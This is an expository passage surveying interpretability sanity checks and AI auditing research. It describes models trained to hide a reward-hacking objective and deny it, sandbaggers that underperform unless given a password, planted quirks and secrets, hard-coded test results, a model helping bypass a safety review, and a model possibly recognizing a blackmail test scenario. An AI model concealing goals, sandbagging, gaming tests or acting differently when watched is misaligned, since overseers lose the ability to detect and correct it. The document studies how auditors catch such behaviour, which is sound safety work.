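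Guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network in every case, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that it can't help with debugging a model was too broad. But its heat maps are often used on ordinary photos, and someone who sees the map for an ordinary photo of a bird still can't tell whether a trained network or a scrambled one produced it.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a method that converted the weights into random-looking speckles would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with its own heat maps, reports that they change after scrambling, and still goes too far in concluding from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

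### Readable features in an untrained language model

Sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into features that people can label, can produce the same illusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues scrambled the weights of several open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

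The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each feature after seeing texts in which it was active. The model then had to use the label to recognize texts with the right words marked. Performance on this task is a common measure of how interpretable features are.

The scores for the trained and scrambled networks overlapped for the largest model tested, and the gap between them was larger in the smallest models. In a control condition, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

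One feature from a scrambled network was active for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature can arise without any understanding of names, because the word enters the network as the same numbers each time, and random layers can preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. The automatic label described a much more abstract concept, "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

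Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores missed. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the scrambled networks mostly still responded to one word or a few. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find more in a trained network than in a scrambled one, and they don't rule out that they do. Claude's "6 plus 9" feature is harder to dismiss in this way because it depends on two numbers at once.

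### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, the pattern of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activation. In one version, the researchers fixed all the directions at random values. In another, they let training adjust each direction but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction.

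On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the second version scored 0.87 for interpretability and a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Guessing would have scored 0.50, so nearly all of the apparent success was possible without fully trained directions.

The partly random autoencoder also did well in an intervention test. The researchers replaced features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The partly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. Successful interventions are weaker evidence than they seem, because features with largely random directions can support them too.

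But training could still change these directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random starting point is close to a right angle with almost any useful direction. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed, the intervention score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training them clearly helps, though less than many people would have expected.

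A test with artificial data gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four popular kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

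Even correct experiments on a network's internals may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" and output 1 if either is true.

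The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could examine every possible part of it. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each sub-network, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. To test each candidate, they copied part of the network's internal state from one input into its computation for another. The candidate counted as a match only if the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

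Some of the 85 sub-networks may duplicate each other, like two sentences in a prompt that both state the returns policy. Several explanations of where the computation happens could then be true at once. But duplication doesn't explain why one sub-network has hundreds of interpretations.

It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four basic inputs, so there's little behavior that could rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models perform many more tasks, which might reduce the number further. But they are also much larger, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

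### How researchers can test an internal explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines explanations in this field as causal and falsifiable, meaning that they must describe how the model gets from input to output and that experiments must be able to prove them wrong. By this standard, a heat map or a labeled feature is at most a hypothesis.

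The "Stark" feature shows why researchers need more than one kind of test. If the label about authority were right, the feature should also be active for "king" and "owner". Testing the feature on those words, which the researchers hadn't used to write the label, would probably refute that label. The label "the word *Stark*" would pass the same test and be correct, but only a comparison with a random network reveals that a feature like this doesn't require training.

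Interventions then show whether the model uses a feature. For example, Ameisen and colleagues changed the year in Claude's citation by replacing its "6 plus 9" feature. This is good evidence because it was an intervention and because the feature's label, which was based on sums, correctly predicted the effect in a bibliography. Checking whether a scrambled network has similar features would make the evidence stronger.

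These tests can rule out many bad explanations and still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues consider whether that matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output could use any of its explanations. The choice matters if two explanations agree on every tested input but disagree on a new one. Users face the same problem when they explain a model from its outputs.

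### What access to the internals guarantees

Anyone with a network's weights can check an explanation by changing or scrambling any part of the network. But this access doesn't guarantee that a readable summary of the computation is faithful. The people who made the errors described in this section had full access, and they made them when turning the network's numbers into pictures or labels.

Users of a hosted model can't run the scrambling test, so if a provider shows them a heat map or a list of features, they should ask how the same method performs on a random network. They can also test the explanation themselves. If a heat map highlights one part of a scan, they can resubmit the scan with that part covered, then with a patch of equal size covered elsewhere instead. If covering the highlighted part doesn't change the output any more than covering the other patch, they have little reason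 to rely on the map, even though the provider calculated it from the model's real weights.

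## A model trained to hide an objective: what auditors found with and without its weights

An auditor may have to examine a model that behaves well in tests and denies having a hidden aim. To find out whether auditors would detect such an aim, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a secret behavior into a model and give the model to people who don't know what the behavior is.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model trained to hide an objective. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective.

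### Chocolate in recipes and a July with 31.0 days

The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic researchers trained the model on generated documents that described 52 such flaws, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly favored movie recommendations and numbers with unnecessary decimal places. The researchers then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit the biases and conceal its objective.

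One of the 52 biases was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any response admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior, so hiding the objective was consistent with pursuing it.

A user might notice that such a model puts chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, or that it says July has 31.0 days. She could explain each as a habit and expect to see it again, but she'd have no reason to connect the two or to expect the model to start encouraging people to vote.

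Someone who knew the objective and the list of biases could predict all of this. Sheshadri and colleagues built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and left five of the biases out of the stage that trained it to exploit them. The copy exploited those five too, although its training data only described them.

### Weights or training data?

The three successful teams could examine both the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

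This result is weaker evidence for access to internals than it looks, because the winning teams also had the training data. That data included documents describing the biases, so a team that found a few of these documents had much of the answer. The teams' internal tools also included a sparse autoencoder that the researchers had trained on the same documents. Giving a team only the weights and an ordinary autoencoder would have better tested what internals contribute.

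In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder for Llama and looked at the 20 most active features. One was active where the model inserted a country's population, an unnecessary decimal or a movie recommendation, and also where the training documents described the biases. The feature therefore connected habits that look unrelated from outside. But in the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they're unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

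Outputs can also reveal more than the fourth team's failure suggests. Marks and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave itself away when it wasn't writing as the assistant, presumably because its concealment training hadn't covered those cases. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant in the third person. At 11.4%, the chance of at least one revealing sample in 20 is

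$$1-(1-0.114)^{20} \approx 0.91.$$

If 1.2% of samples were revealing, 100 samples would give a 70% chance of including at least one. An auditor could easily collect that many, but would still have to recognize the revealing one.

In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after concealment training. Two models with the same objective can therefore differ greatly in how much their outputs reveal about it.

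### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do the auditing instead. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and combined each method with two kinds of concealment training, producing 56 models.

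The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversations where the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
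| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. They worked because a second AI model wrote many varied inputs for them. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The researchers tested five internal tools, which helped with some models. On average, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

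One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because it could use features about AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. With each of two output-only tools, it succeeded in 15.

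These results partly reflect the agent's skill. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have understood the hint. Agents also underused good output-only tools. They never used the basic version of text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

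An auditor can also fail because the model rarely shows its planted behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. The percentages in the table come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their planted behavior more than the original Llama did, but to varying degrees.

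### Secrets a model uses but denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a narrower task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third to answer as though it knew the user's gender. All three denied having this knowledge when asked. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single response, with or without extra evidence.

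When the auditor asked directly, the best output-only methods led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. These methods start a message and let the model continue it. Internal tools also helped in those two cases, but less. No method worked well for the secret word. (The tasks weren't equally hard. Guessing the gender would be right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses for the instruction.)

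Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for why the internal tools did worse. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then. On ordinary requests that required the secret, internal tools clearly helped in most cases. So even an auditor who can read every activation has to find an input that makes the model use the secret.

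### Models that pretend to be weak

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which outputs helped auditors much less (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models for another team to classify. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three were harmless, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

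In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and run probes, which are simple formulas for detecting signs of deception in the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, while flipping a coin would have got two or three right on average. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

The first team had trained sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their outputs looked like those of a model that really was less capable. The probes did better than the output-only methods and correctly detected deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors found it hard to decide when to trust the probes.

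In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors' final score was still only two out of five. This method requires changing the weights but not interpreting them.

Audits can go much better if nobody has trained the model to conceal its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly. A human working with an automated agent caught all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

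### Same behavior, different training

Auditors in these games may partly be detecting how the researchers planted the behavior. For an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model almost entirely on conversations about its word. This left such strong traces in the activations that internal tools looked unrealistically good. When the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, the advantage disappeared.

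Output-only tools can benefit from similar traces. In *AuditBench*, when a model had learned the behavior from documents, having it continue raw text exposed the behavior more than 80% of the time, presumably because it had been trained to produce that kind of text. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from conversations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusting them so that nearly all versions of a model showed its quirk about equally often.

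The versions with the Italian food quirk would have seemed much the same to a user who asked about dinner, but internal tools found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. Activation oracles led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers trained new models on these models' outputs, the new models showed the quirks about as often, but the success rate fell to 16.3%.

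Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models trained directly on a quirk are easier to read partly because the training data are stylistically unnatural. A model trained on another model's ordinary replies doesn't pick up those traces. The quirks were also hard to find, with a success rate of 10.8%, when the researchers mixed them into a late stage of a model's normal training, which is probably closest to how an unwanted behavior would arise in a real product.

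The internal tools did best when they could compare a model with a version that didn't have the quirk. Auditors of a real hosted model may have no such version.

These models had about a billion parameters and silly quirks, so the percentages might be quite different for a large model with a dangerous behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used medical models, also links training choices to audit results, but only as a correlation. The success rates in any of these studies are not estimates of the chance of finding a hidden behavior in ChatGPT or Claude.

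### How much access auditors should have

Before any of these games, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs cause. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

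With access to the weights, auditors could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the activations, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Companies worry about leaks, so the researchers propose that auditors work in secure rooms or run their tools on the weights without being able to copy them.

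Cen and Alur agree that queries aren't always enough, but they argue that query results are the most conclusive evidence because an auditor can attribute them to the system. An output shows what a model did, while a training document or a suspicious feature only suggests what it might do. Queries also don't depend on how a model works, so auditors can repeat the same test after the provider retrains the model or use it to compare models from different companies.

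*AuditBench* supports this argument. In both successful investigations it describes in detail, the agent used a tool's hint to choose a question and then confirmed the behavior in ordinary chat. The features about AI governance wouldn't have proved anything if the model hadn't then criticized AI regulation. Pushing activations toward honesty hurt the investigations, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

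But an auditor can attribute an output to the right system and still misunderstand it. The sandbaggers did give those wrong answers. The auditors mistakenly thought that one of them couldn't do better, and only training showed that it could. Casper and colleagues had rightly warned about this kind of failure, and the game is a good example of it.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the model is harmless, and decides in advance what rate of false accusations is acceptable. The sandbagging game shows why this is useful, because the auditors accused every harmless model, and a company accused on evidence like that would have had a legitimate complaint.

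In these experiments, reading activations sometimes helped but rarely beat a good set of queries. Training data probably made a big difference in Anthropic's game, and permission to train the model did in the sandbagging game. An auditor who can ask for only one thing beyond queries should probably ask for one of those two. Training data may be less useful for a real model than it was in Anthropic's game, because the cause of a problem won't necessarily be spelled out in documents. OpenAI, for example, traced the flattery in a ChatGPT update to a change in reward signals.

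The success of output-only tools also shouldn't reassure ordinary users much. Cywiński and colleagues count some methods as output-only, such as having a model finish a user's half-written message, that they note go beyond standard API access. Someone who can only chat is closer to the position of the agent with the 35.5% result in the table, and that agent already suspected there was something to find.

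### Inputs nobody tried

One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Suppose a novelist shows it 100 drafts, gets sensible criticism every time, and concludes that it gives balanced feedback. Her conclusion is true of every input she has tried, and she can use it to predict the model's response to her next draft. But she has no way of knowing that it would be false for an Anthropic researcher.

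More tests of the same kind wouldn't help her. Earlier, 300 tests without a bad answer allowed the shop to conclude that fewer than about 1% of answers were bad, but only for questions like the ones it had tested. If one conversation in 100,000 contains whatever sets off a hidden behavior, the chance that 300 randomly chosen conversations include it is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{300} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.3%. A password is worse still. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, and trying them all would take more than six years at 1,000 a second.

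None of the tools in *AuditBench* that use model internals helped the agent discover the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, it discovered the favoritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to try telling the model that it was talking to people from different AI companies.

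Users who can't do this can at least vary the context they give as well as their wording. The novelist could say that she works for a publisher, a rival company or the model's own developer, and see whether the feedback changes. This works for triggers that somebody might guess, such as an employer's name, but not for a password.

Access to internals may help auditors find a quirk even when their prompts don't elicit it. Szablewski and colleagues ran their activation oracles on prompts unrelated to the quirks. For most of the models, the outputs showed almost no sign of the quirk, but the oracles could often identify it from the activations. An auditor could therefore discover a preference for Italian food without asking about food. However, this worked only about one time in six for the models that had learned a quirk from another model's outputs.

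## A coding mistake explained by renaming two parameters: prompt edits against activation readers

In the auditing games, researchers trained the odd behavior into the model. When an ordinary model gives a user an odd answer, nobody intended it or knows the cause in advance.

For example, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

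```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma said it was between 2 and 9.

Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in only one of 30 when they were named `a` and `b` and the rest of the code was unchanged. Adam Karvonen and three colleagues published this case in August 2026 in *Would this change your answer?*. According to them, the names `max` and `min` suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma follows the names instead of the arithmetic. A hurried programmer might do the same, since the function is badly named.

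### One change at a time

Renaming the parameters is a controlled experiment. The two sets of answers differ only because of the names and chance, and it's easy to estimate how much chance could contribute. If $p$ and $p'$ are the shares of answers with the mistake before and after the edit, and $n$ is the number of answers on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{p'(1-p')}{n}}.$$

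The mistake's frequency fell from 26/30 to 1/30, a drop of 83 percentage points (standard error 7 points) that chance can't plausibly explain.

An AI agent ran this experiment along with several others:

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original (`max`, `min`) | 87% |
| A comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
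| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

These results explain much more than the first edit alone. Neither `max` nor `min` causes many mistakes without the other. `upper` and `lower` cause fewer mistakes than the original pair but far more than neutral names. Someone who knew this could reasonably predict mistakes with `high` and `low`, which the agent didn't try.

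The agent also wrote a report on the causes, which overstates one conclusion. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because Gemma still made the mistake when asked to look for bugs. But that request halved the mistake rate. The researchers expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured results.

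The edits show which part of the input mattered, but they don't show how Gemma computes its answer or what in its training gave it this habit.

### How CHIVE finds such cases

The researchers call their procedure CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It starts by running a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.

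Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A prompt goes forward if it scores at least 3 and the behavior appears in at least 30% of the answers. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior, such as whether an answer gives the wrong range. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so nobody can redefine the behavior to suit a theory.

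Next, an Opus agent makes 10 to 15 different edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to every answer. Finally, an AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep cases with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

Each case costs about $1.90: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. This doesn't include running Gemma, which the researchers did on their own computers. They think one judgment per case would probably be enough instead of five, which would save about $0.60.

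Some causes would be hard to guess. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

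The researchers turn the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the rest. The wide gap makes mislabeling by chance unlikely. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect. With 30 answers with the edit and 30 without, the two measured rates will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50.

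### Two tools that put activations into words

The researchers used thousands of these claims to test whether tools that read activations help predict what an edit will do. They tried sparse autoencoders and two newer tools that produce ordinary sentences.

The first is the activation oracle, which the auditing agents in *AuditBench* also used. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train it to answer questions about activations. A researcher runs the target on some text, such as a movie review, and records its activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The recorded activations enter the oracle at the placeholders:

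$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the recorded one. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ and adds it to $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it describes a system prompt it isn't given. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the recorded activations.

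*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles are hard to judge partly because they can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. These answers may be good, but a person with the transcript could have worked out everything in them.

The second tool is the natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor, $AR$, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training makes the average error

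$$\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

as small as possible. Unlike an oracle, an NLA doesn't need questions with known answers, and a user doesn't have to know what to ask.

The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true sentences. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly prevented this by first training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude.

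The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage didn't mention. Themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens, so the researchers read the descriptions mainly for recurring themes.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each description of a single activation is about 500 tokens long.

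### Predicting what an edit will do

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with only the transcript and once with each tool, with up to five uses per claim. This also tests counterfactual simulatability, but the behavior is a strange answer to an open-ended prompt instead of a yes-or-no prediction about a patient.

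The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison, the results were:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
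| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning. Varying the number of tool calls made no real difference. Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

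The tools changed Opus's predictions, mostly by making it more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy was about 73% without the NLA and 72% with it.

This negative result is more convincing because the researchers who found it had reason to hope the tools would do well. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and his three coauthors helped develop both oracles and NLAs.

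### Why the descriptions didn't help

The researchers looked most closely at the NLA's output. Of 479 true claims, only three (0.6%) came with a description explicitly stating that the edited part of the prompt caused the behavior. Checking every token in the transcripts, in case Opus had looked at the wrong ones, raised the figure only to 1.2%.

Descriptions that gave weaker hints in support of the claim turned up for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction based on the transcript improved the AUROC by only 0.001, so almost everything useful in them was already in the transcript.

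Sometimes a description did supply something new. A user had pasted in code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software. Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. Opus first thought that the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization and never decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorized an association between the expression and compiler optimization. Opus then correctly predicted that Gemma would give the same explanation for the expression by itself.

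In another case, the NLA's descriptions misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as a default setting for an unrelated tool. Opus first identified this setting as the likely source. It then read NLA descriptions about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it stopped Gemma from looking up xqc.

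Both sets of descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma represented. But a description can list "famous streamer" without showing whether that idea led Gemma to choose the channel or came along with the name after Gemma copied it.

The tools did better on implanted behaviors in the auditing games, probably in part because an auditor can look for a concept that is in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, such as a model's secret word. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, it doesn't stand out this way, because activations normally represent what is in the prompt.

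### Whether the test was fair to the tools

The researchers point out that their test favors prompt edits, since they obtained every label by editing a prompt. Anyone who can send requests to the model could skip the predictions and run the edits. The researchers also allowed the tools to read activations but not change them. Methods that change activations, like the ones that tested Claude's addition features, might have done better, but changing a model's representation of the edited words comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

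The researchers don't know how well an ideal predictor could do, because some of these edits may have effects that nobody could foresee. Most of the behaviors were also fairly simple mistakes or odd choices, and the researchers suggest that a model might have a clearer representation of more deliberate behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. But they say that failing on simple cases with checkable causes isn't encouraging for harder ones.

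Defenders of activation readers can reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that an investigator then tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Prompt editing could not have found those examples.

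But researchers may not have needed the NLA to think of this explanation. Karvonen and his colleagues gave older Claude models a short description of the behavior and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed the right cause among its first three in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Three other examples from the NLA paper gave similar results. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, so this is only moderately strong evidence.

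### When a model recognizes a test

Editing the prompt works badly if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would seriously harm someone, and the model behaves well in a simulated scenario. It might always behave well, or it might have done so only because it recognized the simulation. The developer could make the scenario more realistic and see whether the behavior changes, but it's hard to build a convincing scenario in which an AI has the chance to kill a person.

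This example comes from a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the paper. The commenter is presumably Samuel Marks, since he refers to "our paper" and a reply mentions "Sam's comment". He considers the negative result a reason to think less of the tools, but he never expected them to be most useful for behaviors that prompt edits can explain.

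His other example is an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice. If a model gave a mathematician a long proof with an error that only the model could recognize, she couldn't measure how often such errors occur, so she couldn't tell whether editing the prompt removed them. The activations might still show that the model represented the proof as wrong. This hope is reasonable but harder to test than the first one, because the researchers would need errors that they knew about.

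One of Anthropic's safety tests provides some evidence about test awareness. In the test, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believed, so they checked whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if at least one description mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of responses met this criterion. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Such descriptions also tended to become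 rarer when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages themselves don't mean much. If the grading software wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.05,$$

so about 5% of responses would appear to show awareness by mistake. The method also misses things. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in plain words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the results only to compare one test with another.

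Even a perfect detector of awareness wouldn't show that the awareness changed the model's behavior. Testing that requires suppressing the awareness and seeing what the model does. Anthropic's researchers can do this by subtracting a pattern from the activations. This is one of the few experiments in this area with no good equivalent for someone who can only edit prompts.

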